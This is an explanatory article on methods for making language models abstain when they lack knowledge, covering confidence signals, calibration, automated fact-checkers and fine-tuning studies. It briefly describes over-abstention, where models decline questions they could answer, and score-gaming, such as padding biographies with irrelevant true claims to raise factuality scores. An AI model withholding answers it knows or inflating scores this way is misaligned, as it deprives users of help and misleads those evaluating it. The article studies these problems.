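# Teaching language models to say "I don't know": self-knowledge methods and their limits for facts and code

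## What a language model needs in order to say "I don't know"

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots built on such models answer questions on almost any subject. When the model lacks the fact a question calls for, it usually produces an answer anyway. Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood of this kind a *hallucination*. One proposed remedy is *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer all or part of a question because its answer would probably be wrong. The idea is older than language models. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, have long had a "reject option", which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Chow's 1970 work on weighing the harm of an error against the harm of turning a case away.

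### One token at a time

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. Raschka's *autoregressive text generation* shows one round, in which the model receives "Every effort moves you" and produces a comma. The next round starts from the same text with the comma added. This repeats until the model produces a special stop token or reaches a length limit.

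The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how the loop answers a question. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should get a high probability. After the software appends "Charles", the most probable token should be "Darwin".

Now suppose the question is which American television station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. The loop still picks the token with the highest probability, and after a few rounds the model has named a station, in the same sort of sentence it would have used for the right one. The probabilities behind that name may have been low, but they do not appear in the text. Even if they did, they would be an imperfect guide to whether the answer is right, because a token's probability measures how well it continues the text. For example, a model can split its probability between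 "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" when either would be right.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token of existing text, then to imitate good responses to instructions, and then to produce responses that people prefer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that these training algorithms make text predictable and coherent but have no way to ensure that it is true.

Readers do not make up for this very well. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) showed people answers and explanations from three models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations were reworded to match the models' internal probabilities, people judged the answers'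 accuracy better. So those probabilities held useful information that the default text left out.

In a more recent experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Participants who never learned the correct answers came round to the consistently wrong assistant's view 48% of the time and to the consistently right one's 38% of the time. With feedback after each question, the figures were 21% and 67%. Because the wrong assistants were instructed to argue for falsehoods, the experiment is better evidence of how well people detect errors than of the errors models make unprompted. It does suggest that the system itself has to warn people when it may be wrong.

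### Reasons to decline

A model abstains fully when it replies "I don't know" or something equivalent. Partial abstention is anything between that and a plain answer. For example, the model may say that its answer is a guess, or write a biography that describes the person's career but leaves out the birth date.

The main survey of the field, by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), *Know Your Limits*, looks at the decision from three perspectives: the query, the model and human values. Wen and colleagues write it as a function r(x, y) of a question x and a candidate response y. A value of 1 means full abstention, 0 means that the system returns the response, and anything between is partial. Three other functions feed into r, each running from 0 to 1:

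- a(x), the degree to which the question has an answer;
- c(x, y), the model's confidence in its response;
- h, the agreement of the question and the response with human values.

The system abstains if any of these is 0 and answers if all are 1. For values in between, the designer chooses how to combine them, for instance by a weighted average or a threshold.

Refusing harmful requests belongs to h and is a separate subject with its own methods. Abstention research often treats the other two, a and c, together, although they require different knowledge. Some questions have no answer that anyone could give, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. Others leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who states a prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's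 weight. In both cases the problem is in the question, and every model should respond in much the same way.

This section covers the remaining case, in which the question is sound and has a known answer, but the model does not know it. The right behaviour then differs between models, and it can change when a developer retrains the same model. Here, "knowing" means answering reliably, and a model's *knowledge boundary* separates the questions it can answer reliably from those it cannot.

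Some evidence suggests that the different reasons for not answering need separate treatment. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which coped fairly well with questions to which nobody has the answer and much worse with false premises or missing details. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect unanswerable questions from the internal activity of six newer models. A classifier trained on one set of mathematics problems with missing quantities also worked on another such set, and the same held for reading passages that lacked the answer. They could not establish whether questions that nobody can answer produce different internal activity from questions with missing information, because the result changed with the layer of the network and with controls for wording. Neither study measures whether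 a model lacks a particular fact, so a good score on unanswerable questions is weak evidence that a model can recognize what it does not know.

Abstention may not be the right response to ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends it for ambiguous questions, but recommends looking things up or further training where the model lacks knowledge. When search is available, it is often better than abstaining. But the system still has to recognise that it needs to search, as *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues, and it has to decide how far to trust the results.

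### The parts of an abstaining system

A language model can be made to say "I don't know" always or never. The difficulty is getting it to say so when its answer would be wrong and to answer otherwise. Methods for this draw on four components, though few need all four in explicit form.

One requirement is a *label* that records whether the model knows the answer to a question. A developer can ask the model a practice question several times, compare the replies with a trusted reference, and mark the question as known or unknown. The label describes one version of one model and goes out of date when the model changes.

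At the moment of use there is no reference to compare with, so the system needs a *confidence signal*, meaning any number taken from the model or its outputs that helps to estimate whether an answer is correct. The probabilities of the tokens are one source. Another is the model's own statement, such as "I am 80% sure", and a third is its behaviour, including how much it hedges. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy while its stated percentages do not, or the reverse. (Whether such statements amount to *introspection*, a use of internal information that an outside observer could not infer, is a further question.)

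The system then needs a way to turn the confidence signal into a decision to answer or abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. In selective answering, the model always drafts an answer, and a rule outside the model withholds the draft if the confidence signal falls below a threshold. In abstention training, the developer trains the model itself to refuse instead of answering. The threshold is easy to change, so a hospital and a quiz app can run the same model with different tolerances for error, whereas abstention training more or less fixes how often the model answers.

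The last component is a *score* for the outcome. If "I don't know" earns no points, guessing is the better policy.

### Counting gains and losses

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its developer then gives it a way to abstain, and it declines 30 of them. It would have gotten 25 of those 30 wrong and 5 right.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 55 | 15 | 70 |
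| Model abstains | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the model answers, here 70%. *Selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those questions, 55 out of 70, or about 79%. Some authors report the complement, about 21%, and call it risk. Abstaining also loses five right answers (bottom left of the table, in the abstention row), a twelfth of the 60 that the model could have given. Saying "I don't know" to questions that the model would have answered correctly is called *over-abstention*. Overall, abstaining lowers accuracy from 60% to 55% and reduces the number of wrong answers from 40 to 15.

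Someone has to see those five answers to know that they would have been right. This is simple with selective answering because the drafts exist. With abstention training, researchers usually compare the trained model with the model before training, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the training may also have changed the answers. Risk can therefore fall because the answers are better, as well as because the model chooses better when to withhold them.

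Authors use terms differently, and "hallucination rate" is the most likely to mislead. Zhang and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, which gives 15% in the example. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, which gives 15 out of 45, or 33%.

Neither figure alone shows whether the model chose the right questions to decline. If it had declined 30 questions at random, it would on average have withheld 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones, leaving 42 right and 28 wrong. The hallucination rate would fall by either definition, but selective accuracy would stay at 60%.

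Selective accuracy has a weakness because a model can raise it by answering only the easiest questions. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison holds coverage fixed or plots risk against coverage across all thresholds.

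The benchmark *PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether models decline questions about concepts that do not exist. The three models that declined most often were all small (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B), and they also tended to decline questions about real concepts more often than other models did. Part of their apparent caution may be a general tendency to decline questions.

### Calibration and discrimination

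How well a threshold can work depends on the confidence signal, which has two properties that are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches observed accuracy. If a signal is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. *Discrimination* is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

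If the model gets 60 of the same 100 questions right, a signal that assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But it has an AUC of 0.5 and is useless for deciding when to abstain, because any threshold either accepts all the answers or rejects them all.

A second signal assigns 90% confidence to 50 of the answers, 45 of them right, and 30% to the other 50, 15 of them right. It is also perfectly calibrated, with the same 60% average, but its AUC is about 0.81. Any threshold between the two values gives 50% coverage with 90% selective accuracy, though the model then withholds the 15 right answers in the lower group.

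The same pattern appears in milder form in real signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, a signal from the model's internals and a measure of consensus in its behaviour. Their calibration errors were nearly equal, between about 0.036 and 0.043. Yet the consensus measure had more than double the *resolution* of stated confidence, meaning that it was much better at separating groups of answers with high accuracy from groups with low accuracy. The three signals did not cover identical sets of questions, so the exact ratio may not be reliable.

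Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, because it doesn't measure whether the stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Yona and colleagues want evaluations to put discrimination first. Calibration matters most to someone reading "80% sure" on a screen, but discrimination seems more important for deciding when to abstain. A developer can often fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence numbers. Rescaling doesn't change their order, and it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

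When a model is weak at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, it can have to withhold many right answers to keep errors low. In the studies of factual question answering that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71. To bring errors down to 5% of the answers it gave, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%. The share dropped below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or above, which is higher than they found for any method on questions of this kind. These percentages come from simulated data and would change with a different spread of confidence values.

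## Checking generated sentences against reference facts

An answer key is enough to label what a model knows when each answer is a single name or date. But a generated paragraph can mix facts the model has learned with details it has made up. One proposal is to match each generated sentence with a *reference fact*, a statement in a trusted source such as an encyclopedia. Agreement between the two would show that the model knows the fact, and conflict would show that it doesn't.

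A whole sentence is often too large to check as one unit. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. Methods therefore usually check *factual fragments* (also called atomic facts or claims), which are small enough to be true or false on their own.

### A biography, step by step

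Suppose a model writes this about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano:

> Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician born in 1858. He proved that arithmetic is incomplete. He taught in Turin, where he played chess with his students.

The second sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. (The error is an example from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, a philosophical article that comes up again below.)

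First, a program, usually another language model, splits the generated text into fragments. It should replace pronouns with names, such as "he" with "Peano", so that each fragment makes sense alone. The program then searches a trusted source for passages about each fragment. Finally, a judge, also usually a language model, decides whether the passages support the fragment, contradict it or do neither.

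A fragment that passes one round of checking could still be a lucky guess, so the developer asks for the biography nine more times and counts how often each fragment appears. The counts below are invented, and the example assumes the encyclopedia has nothing about chess.

| Fragment | Reference | Samples with the same content | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peano was Italian | supports | 10 of 10 | known |
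| Peano was a mathematician | supports | 10 of 10 | known |
| Peano was born in 1858 | supports | 3 of 10 (other years in the rest) | lucky guess |
| Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete | contradicts | 9 of 10 | stable error |
| Peano taught in Turin | supports | 8 of 10 (no place in the rest) | probably known |
| Peano played chess with his students | silent | 1 of 10 | undecided |

With only the reference check, the birth year would have counted as knowledge, and with only the repetition check, so would the incompleteness proof. A missing fragment is also weaker evidence of ignorance than a conflicting one, because a short biography may leave out Turin. In that case, the developer can ask the model directly where Peano taught.

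In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods. One of them, FAITH, uses repetition in a similar way for short answers. It samples several replies to each training question and measures how consistent they are. It then assigns the question to one of four states, depending on whether the model seems to have the knowledge and whether its answer reflects that knowledge.

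### The main checkers

Researchers built most claim checkers to score models, and only later used them to label what a model knows. FActScore is the fraction of fragments in a response that are supported, averaged over the responses in which the model did not abstain. The Peano biography would get 4 out of 6, or 67%.

Min and colleagues first had people check generated biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58% and the older InstructGPT 42%. Two annotators labelling the same fragments agreed on 88% to 96%, depending on the model. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves passages and asks a language model whether each fragment is true or false. For each model they tested, the best variant of this automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score.

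That figure is less reassuring for a developer who wants to label individual fragments, because a checker that wrongly accepts ten false fragments and wrongly rejects ten true ones still gets the average exactly right. ChatGPT judged individual fragments better than the alternative did, but most of its errors were unsupported fragments that it accepted.

SAFE, from 2024, extended the approach to other subjects and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It also added a step to rewrite vague references and another to discard irrelevant fragments. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) reported that processing 100 claims with SAFE took 35 minutes using GPT-4. They also found that SAFE split text too finely. From a remark about a museum, Longwood House, it extracted four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Trivial claims like this are easy to support and raise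 the score.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, opinions and fiction. It uses neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns such as "he" or "it". In 93% of comparisons, annotators preferred its list of claims to SAFE's. The final score is F1, calculated as 2PR/(P + R). Precision P is the share of claims that are supported, and recall R is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. K is the typical number of claims in responses of that kind. With a K of 8, the Peano biography has a precision of 4/6, a recall of 4/8 and a score of 57%.

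FActScore leaves abstentions out, so a model can raise its score by declining to answer about every obscure name. VeriScore gives zero to any response without supported claims, so "I don't know" gets the same score as a page of invented claims. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of fragments alongside the score, and both are needed to evaluate a model that is supposed to decline some questions.

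Much of the later work has tried to reduce the time and model calls that checking takes. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches and 100 seconds to check a typical response, which has 14 sentences and 23 claims. They trained a small model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, which was 6.6 times faster. Its scores for individual responses had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. This measures agreement with another checker, so copying VeriScore's mistakes would also raise the correlation. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure.

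*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only some sentences before checking them. The system draws a graph of the people, places and things that a sentence connects. If the graph is small and in one piece, the system checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks the connections separately and searches again for those it can't settle. This took 26 model calls per response, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE.

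EAVer goes further and trains one model to run the whole check. It groups related claims, searches only when it is unsure and reuses what it finds. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, compared it with earlier checkers on texts in which people had labelled the claims:

| Checker | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6% | 47% |
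| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | none | 72.2% | 42% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1% | 36% |

(Macro-F1 averages the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones. The search counts also include a second set of texts.)

The comparison is somewhat rough because it covers only claims worded similarly to an annotator's, and FActScore and VeriScore had fewer of those. Still, even the best checkers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. If a developer used those verdicts as labels, these unsupported claims would enter the training data as things the model knows. This matters for HALT, a fine-tuning method in the next section that depends on such a checker.

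Human annotators also disagree with each other. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Song and colleagues measured 0.73 among three annotators who judged general claims against search results. For scientific claims, *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports only 0.30 between annotators and 0.27 between VeriScore and the annotators. VeriScore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither would give a developer dependable labels. The 0.27 may even be too high, since the annotators mostly worked from the search results that VeriScore had retrieved.

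### Where the steps go wrong

Language models are good at splitting simple text into separate claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original text and 13 that made no sense without context. Most of that text was biographical or similarly factual, and arguments are harder to split. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that a karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other. The Peano biography could fail in the same way. If it had dated his supposed proof to 1931, a careless splitter might produce "the incompleteness proof dates from 1931", which is true of Gödel's proof.

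Wikipedia may lack the fact needed to check a sentence, or have it on a page that the checker doesn't consult. Min and colleagues examined 30 fragments from the search engine Perplexity that annotators had marked as unsupported. Three of the labels were mistakes, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page. One writer's work for the newspaper *Românul* appeared only on the newspaper's page. In another case, Wikipedia gave inconsistent information about how many awards a film had brought its director. References also go out of date. A checker that uses last year's copy of an encyclopedia will reject the correct name of a company's new chief executive and accept the predecessor's.

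According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), FActScore assumes that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *FactReasoner* (2025) estimates the probability of each claim from the logical relations among all the claims and retrieved passages, rather than judging each claim separately. This seems better suited to sources that disagree, although it still can't make up for a missing source.

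It is unclear how much the choice of evidence source matters. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in SAFE and reported very little effect. Amatya and colleagues found that switching the source changed scores more than any of the five training methods they compared. The two studies scored long answers with different checkers, SAFE and VeriScore, which may explain part of the difference.

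The most serious problem for the proposal is that search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left about 42% undecided. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore puts contradicted and undecided claims in one "unsupported" category. Only 9 of the 144 claims in that category were contradicted. In a separate sample of GPT-4o's claims, VeriScore marked as unsupported the claim that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. The claim may well be true, but no search result mentioned both the tigers and the era.

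For a score this is tolerable. As a label of what the model knows, it is badly wrong, because a developer who trains a model to abstain on every unsupported claim will also train it to withhold obscure truths. Treating silence as a pass would be no better. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and obscure people are also the ones about whom references have least to offer. The safest course is to leave undecided fragments out of the training data, at the price of learning little about rare subjects. (With a computer program, running the code can sometimes settle what no reference does.)

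ElementCheck distinguishes claims that the reference facts contradict from claims they don't address, but with limited success. On sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore covered, ElementCheck's accuracy averaged over the three verdicts (supported, contradicted or not addressed) was 57%, compared with 52% for VeriScore and 33% for chance. When there were only two verdicts, supported or not, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the systems.

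A checker that verifies each claim separately can miss errors when people share a name. For example, a model might write that Michael Jordan won six basketball championships and is a professor at Berkeley. The first claim is true of the athlete and the second of a computer scientist, so the checker can approve both, although no single person fits the description. To catch the error, it has to decide which person the text is about and check every claim against facts about that person.

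**Relevance.** A true claim may be irrelevant to the question, so a model can look knowledgeable by adding safe facts while failing to answer. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the responses of the models that answered at length, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points. One training method rewarded any supported claim, and 36% of the biographies from the resulting model contained irrelevant claims.

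Sampling several answers to the same question exposes lucky guesses, but checking ten answers takes about ten times as long as checking one, or roughly 17 minutes per question at VeriScore's speed. Sampling also can't expose errors that the model makes every time, so the developer still needs the reference to catch them.

### The theorem that language models are not factual

The failures described so far are practical, and better software could reduce them. A stronger objection is that a language model has no access to truth. *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) states this objection as a theorem.

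The model learns from a body of text C. Given a prompt P, it outputs the most probable string, ŷ. A function R maps each sentence to the state of the world it describes, and a function V₀ assigns 1 to states that are real and 0 to the others. The output is true if V₀(R(ŷ)) = 1. By Theorem 4.5, the most probable output is not necessarily true.

The proof considers two worlds with the same texts and the same prompt. The generated sentence ŷ is true in one world and false in the other. The model receives only the texts and the prompt, so it outputs ŷ in both. We could be in the world where ŷ is false. A second theorem extends the result to models trained only on true sentences, because a model can combine parts of those sentences into new ones. For example, a model trained on accurate sentences about Peano and Gödel can still generate the claim that Peano proved incompleteness.

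The argument assumes that every sentence is unambiguous and describes exactly one state of the world. It also assumes that training never includes information about which sentences are true, and that the same texts could exist whatever the facts were. The last assumption is logically acceptable, but it leaves out most of what makes language models useful. In reality, people wrote that Gödel proved incompleteness because he did, so the texts contain a lot of evidence about the facts.

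Bouyamourn accepts that the result "does not say that LLMs always hallucinate", and the result includes no error rate. A model that made one mistake in a million answers would still count as "not factual", as would a historian who had learned everything from books. Training on a fact-checker's verdicts would relax one of the assumptions, since the verdicts carry information about truth, but it would not guarantee that unchecked sentences are true.

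The paper's remedy is a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune. The system first collects verified sentences, for example from an encyclopedia, and learns their paraphrases. A language model then generates a candidate answer. The system prints the candidate if it matches or paraphrases a verified sentence. Otherwise it prints "I don't know."

The theorem therefore doesn't limit abstention here, because the filter adds the information about truth that the model lacked. If the verified sentences are correct and the system recognizes paraphrases perfectly, everything it asserts is true. The filter would check each fragment about Peano separately, keeping his profession and birth year and dropping the proof and the chess. It doesn't have to distinguish fragments the encyclopedia contradicts from those it omits, although that distinction matters a great deal when labelling what a model knows.

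Abstaining based only on the model's own confidence does not avoid this problem. That confidence also comes from C and P, so it is the same in both imagined worlds, and any answer above the confidence threshold could be false in one of them. Such a system can make errors rare, but it can rule them out only by never answering.

Learn-Babble-Prune's guarantee limits its coverage, because it can assert only what someone has already verified. Bouyamourn presents it as a conceptual contribution without experiments, and notes that generating answers and discarding most of them is inefficient. He adds that people dispute what counts as evidence in some fields, and that strict factuality may be too high a bar for some uses. The procedure also does not measure what the model knows, because it would reject a correct answer missing from the encyclopedia.

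### Whether the words refer to anything

Checking a generated sentence against facts about Peano assumes that the sentence refers to Peano. According to one sceptical argument, a language model's sentences do not refer to him, because the model has received only strings of symbols and has never encountered the things they stand for. On this view, its output merely resembles meaningful language.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply with externalism, the view in philosophy of language that a word gets its reference from its history of use. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about Peano is a false sentence saying he proved incompleteness. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though only Gödel fits the description. Luke's word refers to Peano because a chain of use connects it to him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence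 in the sand, the pattern would refer to nobody because it would have no such chain.

A model's training texts have such histories too, whether or not the model can access them. So even if a model receives only text, it does not follow that its words fail to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that the words do refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, and whether it can intend, in some minimal way, to use words as that community does. Reference depends on the first question and perhaps on the second. They are more confident about ambiguous words, because one can often tell from the surrounding text, or from the model's internal representation of the word, whether "kiwi" means the bird or the fruit. The same clues might help distinguish two people called Michael Jordan.

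This disagrees with Bouyamourn less than it seems to. His theorem is compatible with the sentences referring, since it assigns each one a state of the world. Its claim is that training doesn't reveal which of those states obtain. Similarly, Luke's word refers to Peano, but his belief is still wrong. Externalism can explain how a model's sentence can be false about a particular man, but it gives no reason to expect the sentence to be true or the model to detect when it isn't. The sentences can be fact-checked whether or not they refer, because readers will take them to be about Peano and can be misled.

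### Answers that should come from supplied evidence

Many systems now give the model documents along with the question, and the answer is supposed to come from them. When the documents are inadequate, the model can still answer from memory, and its answer will look the same as one based on the documents. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing the names.

Suppose the question is where Peano taught, and the answer in the document is Turin. The system replaces every name with an invented one of the same type, so that Elian Voss taught in Nova. A model that uses the document should answer "Nova", which the system translates back to "Turin". If the document never mentions where Peano taught, a model may still answer "Turin" from its training data, but that data contains nothing about Elian Voss. The system makes three such versions and returns the original answer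 if at least two of the translated answers agree with it, and otherwise abstains.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Twin Worlds on unanswerable questions from the FaithEval benchmark. GPT-5.1 abstained on 5% of them without help and 70% with Twin Worlds. A rival method that scores whether the evidence is sufficient reached 71%, but it also abstained on half the questions in another benchmark, MIRAGE, where Twin Worlds abstained on 0.5%. Two other models using Twin Worlds abstained on 64% and 66% of the FaithEval questions, so they still answered about a third of them.

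The researchers also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which the model gave consistent answers and the evidence looked sufficient. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of them, compared with 9% for the method based on consistency and 11% for the one based on sufficiency. Those two were bound to do badly because the researchers had chosen questions on which they failed. A fairer comparison is with the best of the other methods, which abstained on 31%.

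Human judgments of whether the evidence was sufficient matched the system's decision in 83.5% of 200 cases. The method needs recognizable names, so it doesn't work for mathematics, and all the tests were in English. It may also reject good answers that combine the document with background knowledge, such as knowing that Turin is in Italy, because no model has background knowledge about Nova.

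## Fine-tuning a model to stop where its knowledge stops

Once a developer has estimated what a model knows, they can train it to stay within that knowledge. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a *base model*, trained only to continue text, learns to imitate good responses. In 2023 two researchers argued that this step can cause hallucination even when every answer in the training set is correct.

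### How a correct answer could teach guessing

In a talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described the base model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Suppose a training question asks for the genre of *Star Wars*. The base model already has the answer, science fiction, so the example teaches it to output what it knows. Suppose another question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If *Solo* is not in the graph, the example teaches the model to name a film anyway. The people who write the training answers cannot tell these cases apart because they do not know what is in the graph.

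Goldberg (2023) spelled the argument out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limiting it to questions that call on the model's own knowledge and leaving aside creative writing and tasks that supply a text to work from. He wrote that a model trained on an answer it does not know may memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm but is of little use. If it generalises instead, it learns to make things up. He saw the same danger in fine-tuning a small public model on ChatGPT's answers. Because the two models know different facts, the small one would learn to invent answers to questions that only ChatGPT could answer, and perhaps to decline questions that it could answer but ChatGPT could not. Both men favoured reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

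Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", but he gave no experiment, and readers objected in the comments. One cited a figure from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper in which supervised models hallucinated less than both base models and models further trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that the figure pooled models of different sizes, and that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest. That reply does not affect the comparison with base models, but fine-tuning could reduce hallucination overall even if the examples with unknown facts increased it, and comparing whole training stages cannot separate the two effects.

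A stronger objection is that fine-tuning might add the missing fact. One commenter thought Schulman meant training only the last few layers of the network. If training instead updates all the weights, it can add *Solo* to the graph, much as the original training would have done, and the model then learns a fact instead of a habit of guessing. Whether ordinary fine-tuning avoids teaching that habit depends on how readily it adds facts and on what else changes when it does.

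### What happens when a model trains on facts it lacks

To test the idea, researchers have to know which training facts are new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, collected 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. For each of ten prompts with different worked examples, they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as Unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. They divided the rest by how often the most probable answer was right: always (HighlyKnown), sometimes (MaybeKnown) or never (WeaklyKnown).

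They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy was at its best, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and accuracy had fallen, by more where the share of unknown facts was higher. A simple equation fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

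accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

So learning unknown facts lowered accuracy by about as much as learning known ones raised it. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 96% at the best stopping point to 56% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

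Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model has no useful information about a training question, the best it can do is a "blind guess", the distribution of answers that scores best on average over all such questions. They predicted that the model would default to this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

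In one test, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions arranged so that the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. The model still chose the right letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards the same even split.

They also fine-tuned the model on trivia questions labelled in three ways. When every question was labelled with its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar questions were labelled "I don't know", it said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions, the model abstained at the same rate whether or not a question was familiar. The "I don't know" labels therefore have to be on questions that this particular model cannot answer.

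The loss of facts the model once knew may have another cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including Qwen 2.5 1.5B. When all the weights were updated, the model learned 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, were updated, it learned 1% of the new facts and kept its accuracy at 93%. The commenter was thus right that updating all the weights can add knowledge, but doing so also damaged existing knowledge.

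Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between similar names. They taught the model which countries invented places were in, giving some places names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. Learning a million facts about the places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for the places with codes. The codes should have done similar harm if the cause were a general habit of guessing or a lack of room for new facts. In their simplified mathematical account, learning one fact shifts the scores for another in proportion to how much the model's internal representations of the two names overlap.

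Their remedy, *self-distillation*, penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. It cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. This result is compatible with the blind guess, because Kang and colleagues studied questions that the model had never been able to answer. However, self-distillation does not train the model to say "I don't know".

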